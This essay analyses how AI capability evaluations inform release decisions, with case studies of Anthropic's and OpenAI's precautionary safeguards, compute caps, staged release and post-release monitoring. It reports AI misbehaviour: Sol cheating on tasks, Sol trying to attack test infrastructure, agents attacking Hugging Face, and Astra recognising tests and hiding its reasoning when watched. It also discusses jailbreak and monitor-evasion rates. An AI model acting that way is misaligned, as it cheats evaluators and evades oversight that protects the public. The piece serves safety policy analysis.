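Many biology and chemistry tests, such as DualChem, consist of questions. A model can answer these correctly and still be little help to a beginner, who also has to handle equipment, notice mistakes and repeat failed steps. The most direct way to find out whether a model helps beginners is to give it to some of them, give others only ordinary resources, and watch both groups do the work.

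*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices. The main outcome was whether participants completed a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. Of the people with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

The trial gives a reason to doubt that high scores on biology questions translate directly into dangerous help, but its main result is based on very few successes. The percentages are consistent with 4 successes among 77 people in one group and 5 among 76 in the other. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates therefore runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI access might have greatly reduced the success rate or nearly tripled it. A developer could fairly cite the trial as evidence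 against an enormous effect on novices, but could not use it to show that the models gave no help.

The models in the trial, which dated from mid-2025, had also been superseded by the time the result was published. By METR's measure, the length of software task that a leading model could complete grew several times over between August 2025 and February 2026. This growth doesn't measure how much better models became at coaching someone in a laboratory, but it does show that the models available when the paper came out were quite different from those tested. No comparable trial of 2026 models has been published.

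Distance from real harm therefore caused two errors. Question tests probably overstated how much mid-2025 models would help a novice, while the trial may understate what later models can do. The second error is more dangerous for a release decision, because a reassuring result from a careful experiment is persuasive even when the models tested are out of date. Readers can guard against it by checking which model versions the participants used. A developer deciding on a new release must still choose between a quick test that is far from the real harm and a realistic one that will probably finish too late to inform the decision.

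### Does every test decay?

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they will be assessed start working towards the measure rather than the goal behind it. This is now called Goodhart's law, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Schools that teach to the test are an example.

Gasser and co-authors apply this to AI in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Developers compete on public tests and organise much of their work around the results, so the tests become part of the system they are supposed to measure from outside. The article compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions while the test ran. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending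 it.

They conclude that this decay is "structural rather than accidental". In their view, a better benchmark is necessary but helps only temporarily, because developers and models will adapt to it too. They want institutions to study how tests fail and change how they oversee AI in response.

They go too far in claiming that models adapt directly to any evaluation because benchmarks feed into what models are trained to achieve. This can be true of a public benchmark that a developer trains against. But a model does not learn from a private test that an outside evaluator runs once before release, unless the developer uses the results in later training.

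Goodhart's law also explains only some of the failures. It fits Sol's cheating, because the model raised its scores by means the tasks did not allow. Evaluation awareness may fit too, if training rewards a model for behaving well in situations that look like tests. But the errors in FrontierMath were there before anyone had optimised for it, and the biology trial went out of date because laboratory work is slow. Leaks can occur when a developer collects training data carelessly, without trying to raise a score. Saturation is ambiguous, since scores may bunch together because developers have trained towards a test for years or because models have become good at the task.

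Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, agree that fixed tests lose their value but believe that investment can restore it. They model how well a single question separates the leading models:

*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the leading models' ability, and *z* is how far the question has leaked or become predictable, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability are equal. A question that every model answers correctly or every model fails cannot distinguish between them, and a fully leaked question is useless at any difficulty. A benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of *d* over its questions, so it falls as models improve and rises when someone adds fresh questions near the models' level.

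In their model, Esposito and Zhang assume that each step up in test difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer people can write the questions. They also expect private benchmark makers to spend too little, since most of the benefit goes to others. If they are right, tests will keep decaying even though people know how to repair them. However, AI tools may lower some of the costs. OpenAI and Epoch both used AI to find errors that human reviewers had missed.

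To compare the leading models, evaluators need questions close to those models' ability, but to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, they need tasks close to the threshold. Once a model passes those tasks, harder questions can show how much better it is than its rivals. They cannot restore the argument that it is below the threshold unless the original tasks were easier than the real harmful act. In that case, the model might still fail a test that resembles the act more closely.

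Recent experience supports both sides. In several cases, better tests have made results meaningful again. The corrected FrontierMath measured ability more accurately than the original, and OpenAI's set of newer software vulnerabilities showed that Astra's hacking score did not come from memory alone. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so no model trained before then can have learned the answers. For later models, Epoch can remove the problems that people or machines solved before the training data ended. The finding that larger benchmarks saturate less also suggests that test design matters.

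But the repairs have not lasted long. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro within months of recommending it. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, three months after the corrected version came out, Astra had scored 97.6% on it and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). Models had become much better at mathematics, so this is not clearly a case of Goodhart's law, but the test no longer separated the best models.

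For capability tests, the evidence favours Esposito and Zhang's view that people can restore a test's meaning if they keep funding the work and finish it before the release. The evidence does not show that tests inevitably lose their meaning, and the weak relation between a benchmark's age and its saturation counts against a strong version of that claim. Gasser and co-authors are more persuasive on tests of behaviour, because harder questions do not help if a model recognises the test, and more realistic scenarios may help only until models learn to recognise those too.

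## How can a release decision be made when the result is ambiguous?

A developer with an unclear result still has to release the model as it is, release it with stronger safeguards, or hold it back. The choice between the first two depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the model is above the capability threshold, the cost *C* of the safeguards, and the loss *L* if a model above the threshold goes out without them. Safeguards cost *C* whatever the model can do, and leaving them out costs *pL* on average. A developer that wants the lowest expected cost should therefore apply them when

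*p* > *C*/*L*

Safeguards can be justified even if the model is probably below the threshold. If the loss from releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards would be 20 times their cost, they are justified whenever the probability that the model is above it is over 5%.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model has a probability of *p* = 0.2 of being above the threshold. Safeguards cost *C* = 1, and releasing the model without them causes a loss of *L* = 20 if it is above the threshold. The expected loss without safeguards is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is more than the cost of adding them, so the developer should add them even though the model is probably below the threshold.

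The developer could also pay for another test. A perfect test would let the developer add safeguards only in the one case in five where the model is above the threshold, reducing the average cost from 1 to 0.2. Such a test is worth running if it costs at most 0.8, including the cost of any delay. If nobody can interpret the result, *p* stays at 0.2, the developer adds safeguards anyway, and the test is worth nothing.

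Even a fairly good test can be worthless here. If 200 of 1,000 models like this one are above the threshold, a test that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will clear 760 models, including 40 that are above the threshold. A cleared model then has a 5.3% chance of being above the threshold, which is still over the cutoff, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. If the test caught 90%, a clean result would lower that probability to 2.7%, below the cutoff, and the test would be worth 0.34.

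These sums assume that people agree on *p*. With a result like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, informed readers may not. Suppose their estimates run from 2% to 40%:

| Probability of being above the threshold | Expected cost without safeguards | Cost with safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | No safeguards |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | Safeguards |
| 40% | 8 | 1 | Safeguards |

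When the cutoff lies inside the range of plausible results, the test does not establish whether the model is above or below it. The release decision then depends on the default, which is what the developer has agreed to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

One argument for defaulting to caution is that adding unnecessary safeguards can do less damage than leaving out necessary ones. Suppose safeguards impose a loss of 1 and prevent a harm of 20. If the chance of that harm is 2%, adding them makes the expected loss 0.6 higher than it would be without them. If the chance is 40%, leaving them out makes it 7 higher. But this argument depends on safeguards being a small burden. If they imposed a loss of 7 instead, adding them at 2% would raise the expected loss by 6.6, while leaving them out at 40% would raise it by only 1.

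The rule also assumes that safeguards work fully. If they prevent only half the loss, the cutoff doubles to 10%, and a model released with them still carries half the risk. The rule further assumes that someone can estimate *L*. If the loss were 4 instead of 20, the cutoff would be 25%, and the model with *p* = 0.2 could be released without safeguards.

Companies have published little that would help with this estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The study scored written commitments, so some companies may have better unpublished estimates.

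### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model. The company's policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this.

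In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which aim to show that it is above one. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually need trials with people. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

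That caution was justified, because the average of such a small control group could easily shift by three points. If it had been 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9. The trial also could not have shown that the model was dangerous by Anthropic's main criterion, because with the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4.

Other results conflicted. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counted scores under 50% as ruling a model out and scores over 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it did better than experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Another virology test had saturated because the previous model had already exceeded the expert average.

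Anthropic had planned its response before it had these results. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next most advanced model would get stronger protection even if the need was still unproven. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to improve them through use.

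The new safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow class of information about biological weapons, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described the extra computing they required as moderate but gave no figure in its announcement. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests, and kept the option to remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

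Anthropic's announcement repeats its policy's rule for unclear results, which made the safeguards compulsory. Yet the announcement presents the decision as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allowed. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the risk the company could not rule out was a novice terrorist making a far more destructive weapon.

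Anthropic was less strict with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that it tested alongside Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, and neither result ruled out danger. Anthropic still released it without ASL-3 because its uplift in the trial was only 1.70 and outside specialists rated it clearly below Opus 4. Trial participants had used an earlier, probably less capable version. The decision may well have been right, but it shows that the strictness of a rule to act unless danger is ruled out depends on what evidence the developer accepts as ruling it out.

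### OpenAI's two precautionary "High" ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. That rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

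The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions, and it scored below the median expert at repairing faulty laboratory protocols. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten questions that required an extensive literature search, and it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's results on two other tests were hard to use because the agent's behaviour apparently changed during testing. It began answering after one short step of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's.

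Seven experts also tried the agent for three to five hours each. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but it gave wrong details that might delay a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI made its decision because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and a series of improvements could take a model across it even if each looked minor. This reasoning is a good argument against comparing a model only with its predecessor, but it cannot show which model crossed the threshold.

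OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and had automated monitors check all of its traffic. On deliberately difficult examples, the main monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to block, but 35% of its flags were mistakes. OpenAI accepted these mistakes to catch more dangerous content. In ordinary use, the share of mistaken flags could be lower, because most cases are easier, or higher, because dangerous requests are rarer.

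Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as an example for other developers.

OpenAI reasoned differently in February 2026, when it rated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cyber security. It had set "canary thresholds" on three tests, covering isolated hacking skills, consistency, and multi-step attacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a model must pass all three to count as High, but that passing them is not enough to show it is High, partly because none of the tests involves a well-defended network. Earlier models had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

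The difference from the previous model was small on two of the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of attempts on the consistency test, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough. The test had 34 tasks with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts and could be chance. The two models were level on isolated hacking skills. Any fixed cutoff will sometimes separate models that are nearly the same. This one did, and the resulting rating brought new restrictions for users.

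OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes those restrictions. OpenAI reroutes requests that look suspicious to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills, and users who want full access can verify their identity. OpenAI expected this to affect a "very small portion" of traffic but gave no number, and it warned that the system might flag work unrelated to security. Customers complained about the rerouting in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, and quoted a notice that OpenAI might temporarily revoke their access to the model, but a few complaints don't show how common the problem was.

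### Astra, from possible to confirmed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, when its evidence about the model was only a few days old. Without waiting for more evidence, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and testing.

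On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert-led assessments, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but this did not change the rating. If OpenAI was right, its precaution in August put a dangerous model under tighter control 25 days earlier than a rule requiring proof would have.

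OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also mistake other users' legitimate activity for misuse, including long tasks unrelated to cyber security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

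By then OpenAI had decided that Astra was above the threshold, so *p* was no longer the main uncertainty and the release depended on how well the safeguards worked. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for Sol, and other layers of protection had to catch the rest. OpenAI also tested whether models facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but a model that recognised the test might behave just as well, so the evidence for the safeguards can be ambiguous too.

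### Who should carry the burden of proof?

All four decisions followed the same default of taking precautions unless danger is ruled out. A developer could instead take precautions only if danger is shown, or make no general commitment and let its leaders judge each case.

One reason to take precautions unless danger is ruled out is that a demonstrated capability is only a lower bound, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. Safeguards therefore have to cover more than evaluators have seen, though nobody can be certain how much more. Taking precautions by default also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model and can pay for better tests. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards then has a reason to produce results that others can interpret.

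Taken literally, however, the default would never clear a model, because tests cannot establish an upper bound on capability. Developers would then treat every new model as above the threshold, and the rating would no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. This has partly happened in biology. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary High rating in July 2025 and repeated it for GPT-5 in almost the same words. By February 2026 it was also rating GPT-5.3-Codex High in biology, like the other models in the GPT-5 series. A High rating alone does not show whether a model barely reaches the threshold or far exceeds it.

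Over-classification also has direct drawbacks. In the invented example, protecting 50 models that each have a 2% chance of being above the threshold costs 50 and prevents an expected loss of 20. In practice, safeguards also hinder vaccine researchers and people who defend computer networks, because their legitimate requests resemble dangerous ones. A developer that has already paid for safeguards may see little reason to pay for a test that could show they were unnecessary.

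Acting only if danger is shown avoids these drawbacks. It gives the public a clear trigger, and a demonstrated capability is more likely to persuade rival companies and governments to act as well. Under this default, Anthropic and OpenAI would have released Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards. No serious harm is known to have followed from any of these models, but because they were released with the safeguards, this does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

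The main problem with this default is that proof is hard to obtain and may arrive late. The Opus 4 trial could not have met its own main criterion for showing danger, and the randomised biology trial of mid-2025 models was not published until February 2026. This default also rewards weak testing, as Alfour objected.

Company judgement is the most flexible option. OpenAI based its decision about ChatGPT agent on several small signs that no rule tied to one score would have captured. But a company bears most of *C* itself, while other people would suffer most of *L*. If the company in the invented example expected to bear only a tenth of the loss, its cutoff would rise from 5% to 50%, and it would release the model without protection at *p* = 0.2. Reputation, liability and the principles of its staff may lower the cutoff, though outsiders can't measure by how much.

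Outsiders also have trouble predicting what a company will do. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the policies they scored use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, and don't make clear who can make or veto the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry even if no company chose to lower its own standards alone.

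When safeguards impose little burden, applying them unless danger is ruled out is the best of the three options, because missing a dangerous model does much more harm than protecting a harmless one. But this works only if the developer states beforehand what evidence would rule out the danger, and sets a standard that a harmless model could meet. OpenAI's canary thresholds come closest to this, since a model that fails any of the three tests is not rated High. Without such a standard, the decision is left to the company's judgement, or the rating is never revisited.

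### When the safeguard is a halt

In all four cases, the developer could release the model with filters, monitoring or restricted access. A halt costs much more. Suppose that holding back the invented model costs 10 and that no filter would help, perhaps because the danger lies in training the model or using it inside the company. The cutoff rises to 50%, which is above every estimate from 2% to 40%, so the same evidence that did not settle whether to use a filter now favours going ahead.

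OpenAI stopped some work in the summer of 2026, but mostly for reasons other than an unclear capability result. It paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place, and was still delaying some smaller experiments on 1 September. The pause it announced on 7 August came closest to a halt over an unclear capability result, but it covered only internal activities that did not meet the new controls, and OpenAI itself decided when they did.

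None of the four decisions delayed a release until a test had settled what the model could do. Anthropic avoided having to delay Opus 4 by building the safeguards early. In 2026 it weakened its promise to pause, before an unclear result had forced it to choose between pausing and releasing a model without the safeguards. Falling behind a rival because of a pause matters much less to the public than to the company, provided that the rival has equally good safeguards.

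A large enough possible loss could still justify a precautionary halt. If *L* were 1,000 instead of 20, the cutoff for a halt costing 10 would be 1%, and every estimate from 2% to 40% would favour stopping. People who agree about a test result can therefore disagree about a halt because they assume disasters of different sizes, and a better capability test would not settle that disagreement.

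## Which rules still work without a clear capability number?

Lawmakers and companies can attach duties to facts that are easier to establish than a model's ability, such as how much computing power went into it, how large its developer is, or whether an accident has happened. By contrast, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules that are "capability-based" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Such rules need test results that people can interpret. The alternatives can be compared by what triggers the rule, what evidence it needs in place of a capability score, how it fails, and who has adopted it.

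### Computing power and company size

The law firm Cravath (2026) lists the measures that lawmakers can choose from, including benchmark results, revenue, number of users, number of parameters (the model's weights) and the computing power used in training. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly

*operations* = 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold. The model's test results cannot change that figure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using compute and cost as triggers: both rise with capability and risk, developers can measure them early, and outsiders can check them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges that performance sometimes leaps unexpectedly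 for a given amount of compute, and a compute figure cannot reveal such a leap.

Efficiency gains gradually weaken the compute trigger. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^24 operations would match one that takes 10^25 today, but the EU would not presume that it poses systemic risk. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would need capability results to know how far.

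The trigger also does not account for what happens after training. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities depend on its scaffolding (part of the harness) and on the computing power used to run it. In AISI's network attack tests, models were still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt.

The Carnegie Endowment therefore suggests regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models. Regulators would identify them by the revenue or research spending in their accounts. A company would stay covered no matter how efficient its next model is or whether it releases that model. A revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up that sells nothing yet, though a spending test would cover it. Neither test would cover a small group that fine-tunes a powerful downloadable model.

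Lawmakers have already adopted these triggers. The EU uses compute, while California and New York combine it with revenue. These triggers determine who has duties but not which safeguards a particular model needs, so a company-size rule that tells developers to "test and respond appropriately" still depends on the disputed score.

### A cap on compute for AI research

Governments could also limit how fast companies improve their models by regulating how they use their computing power. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests, for example, that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited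 exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all of that work but share the benefit with its competitors.

Two of the group's writers published a more detailed plan on 17 November. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, who ran it and which code or data it involved.
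2. AI systems and human reviewers classify the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something else.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Nobody has to score a model. In the blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a self-reinforcing acceleration once AI systems do AI research) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they say they have little confidence in any single detail.

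The cap fails if companies hide capabilities research. Suppose 10% of the compute labelled as other research actually goes into capabilities. A random sample of 30 projects, weighted by compute, would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If the share is 1%, the chance drops to 26%. In either case, the auditor must still recognise the project from its description. A company could also run research on outside computers that its log does not cover. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic plan would not withstand determined cheating, but they believe extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows.

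The main alternative to a cap is outside safety assessment. AI Futures Project describes a version in which several independent assessors estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government sets a maximum of very roughly 1% a month. Assessors would need to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, which no existing test can do. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would reach about 40% after 17 months, compared with about 64% if each ran a 2% risk. Auditors can count chip-hours far more easily than assessors can estimate risk, and a government would find it harder to use a cap against a company it dislikes, because a cap applies to every company equally.

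AI Futures Project nevertheless prefers risk assessment if assessors do it well, because capping compute at a fixed share gains most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak, and doesn't reward companies for choosing safer methods. These are fair criticisms of the cap as a permanent rule. But good risk assessment depends on the same evidence that has been hard to interpret, so the cap looks like the better rule to start with.

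*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) questions whether the extra compute for safety should come out of capabilities research at all. In one version of its economic model, an AI catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers that to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. This finding depends on assumptions about how reliably extra compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. If it holds, a minimum share of compute for safety research would achieve most of the risk reduction, and that compute would come from customers.

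No government or company appears to have adopted a cap. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. A cap avoids the measurement problem only if it applies from a fixed date, and several proposals also rely on measuring capability. AI Futures Project wants governments to adjust the shares using measurements such as Epoch AI's capability index. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would first define when automated AI research becomes severely risky and shift resources only after a company passes that point. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), ties the safety share to a score on Epoch's index.

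### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a substitute number. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay below them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

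*perplexity* = exp(−(ln *p*1 + ln *p*2 + … + ln *p*n) / *n*)

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Evaluators can calculate perplexity without a harness, and the model has no task to cheat on. But the number depends on the text they choose and on how each model splits it up, and a model that has seen the text in training will score too well. Later training and better tools can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, so the limit would miss those gains, as a training-compute threshold does. Pachocki gave no starting value for the limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, but no developer has yet committed to a figure. Someone would also have to measure whether researchers had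 reached the milestone.

### Arguing from safeguards

A developer can defend a release by arguing that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it. When nobody can interpret the capability tests, the developer cannot support the first argument but may still be able to support the second, because that argument does not depend on the model lacking the ability.

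Either argument can form the core of a safety case, which covers the use of a system "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A developer relying on safeguards could have a good case for offering a model through a monitored service but no case for letting people download it, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

A planned release usually triggers the work, but training or internal use can trigger it too. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wants to improve weight security and the model's alignment first, and plans to wait longer if those improvements are not enough. No test of the new model's capabilities could have informed this decision, because the model did not exist yet.

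The evidence in such a case concerns the safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a monitor catches 80% of the rest, so that 2% succeed. An attacker with 50 tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account the first time the monitor catches a request, that chance falls to about 20%, because on any try the attacker is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. But the attacker may open new accounts, and a disguise that fools the model may also fool the monitor. If every disguise that fooled the model also fooled the monitor, 10% of requests would succeed instead of 2%.

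So somebody has to measure the safeguards. For misuse, this is easier than measuring the model. Testers don't have to worry that a filter is underperforming on purpose, they can easily run thousands of attempts against it, and the company can compare the results with real traffic. But testers can't put a limit on how ingenious attackers will be. A team's failure to get past a filter is weak evidence that nobody can, just as failure to draw out a skill is weak evidence that a model lacks it. Amazon's researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release.

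The measurement gets harder if the danger comes from the model itself. Developers watch for this danger partly by reading the model's written reasoning. In the podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised tests around half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Rodriguez also says the testers told OpenAI before the release that they could not tell whether the model was safe. How strong the containment must be also depends on how good the model is at escaping, which is a capability question. A safeguard-based case therefore replaces a hard measurement with an easier one for misuse, but evaluation awareness and weak elicitation are problems again when the model acts on its own.

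Google DeepMind's framework requires a reviewed safety case before the company releases a model that reaches a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on similar reasoning, without a full safety case, when they released models with precautionary safeguards in 2025.

### Widening access in stages

In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and admits more if nothing serious goes wrong. Astra's release began this way. The first stage needs no capability score because the developer can apply it to every new frontier model, and the evidence for each later stage comes from how the model was used in earlier ones.

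If the first stage of a release produces no serious incident in *n* independent uses, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 incidents if access were widened to 10 million sessions. A developer that would accept no more than 30 could safely widen access only to 100,000 sessions, ten times the first stage. Access would therefore have to grow in many steps, and companies under commercial pressure will want fewer.

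Early users also differ from later ones. Developers usually choose organisations they trust for the first stages, so they learn a lot about accidents but little about deliberate misuse. For the worst harms, the absence of incidents so far does not provide reassurance, because even one would be unacceptable.

Medical device regulation offers a model for making staged release stricter. US Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI medical devices, as described in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for an advance written plan of how the system will change in use and how each change will be validated. An AI developer could likewise state beforehand who gets access next, after how long, and which incidents would stop the expansion. Without such a plan, each stage depends on the company's judgement at the time. Governments can be just as vague about their criteria. The advocacy group ARI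 claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria.

Stages can also apply inside a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for security and safety research if it considers the model safe for internal use. AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of nine months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as recent reports on METR's data suggest, they grow by about 9% in 14 days, by 46% to 76% in 60 to 90 days, and more than fivefold in nine months. The 14-day wait gives researchers some time to examine a model but would hardly slow development.

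These waiting periods differ in what people must measure. Amodei's applies to models with a large gain in capability, so someone must decide what counts as large. AI Futures Project's depends only on when training finished. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026) rates compute caps about as good as such delays or slightly better. It describes using both as ideal, since a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect later.

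One objection to staged release is that holding models back would help foreign rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If American companies released models six months later, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. The estimate is uncertain, but it weakens the objection. Delaying release would not address risks inside the companies, where capabilities would keep growing.

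### Monitoring after release

A rule on monitoring and incident reporting applies when a model goes into use or something goes wrong, and it relies on evidence from logs, complaints and investigations. In March 2026 NIST published a report that divides monitoring into six categories, which Issues in Science and Technology lists. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from NIST.

| Category | What it could reveal about a frontier model |
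|---|---|
| Functionality | The model makes errors in use that it did not make in tests |
| Operational | Agents use far more computing power or tools than expected |
| Human factors | Users act on wrong answers because they trust the model too much |
| Security | Attackers have found a new jailbreak or stolen accounts |
| Compliance | Customers use the model in ways that a law or contract forbids |
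| Large-scale impacts | Fraud or job losses rise across a whole sector |

Evidence from monitoring after release can correct a misleading test. If attackers use a model to do something it failed at in testing, the old score no longer matters. But NIST found that companies and governments still put much more effort into testing before release than into monitoring afterwards, and that monitoring lacks established methods and shared terms. Monitoring reports from two companies may therefore be as hard to compare as their capability scores.

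Monitoring detects harm only after people have been exposed to it. That may be tolerable for fraud, where a company can respond to the first cases and protect others, but not for a biological weapon. Signs of harm may also appear months after the model helped someone cause it. Few reports can mean that little harm occurred or that nobody looked for it, so regulators need audits or random checks of the logs to tell which.

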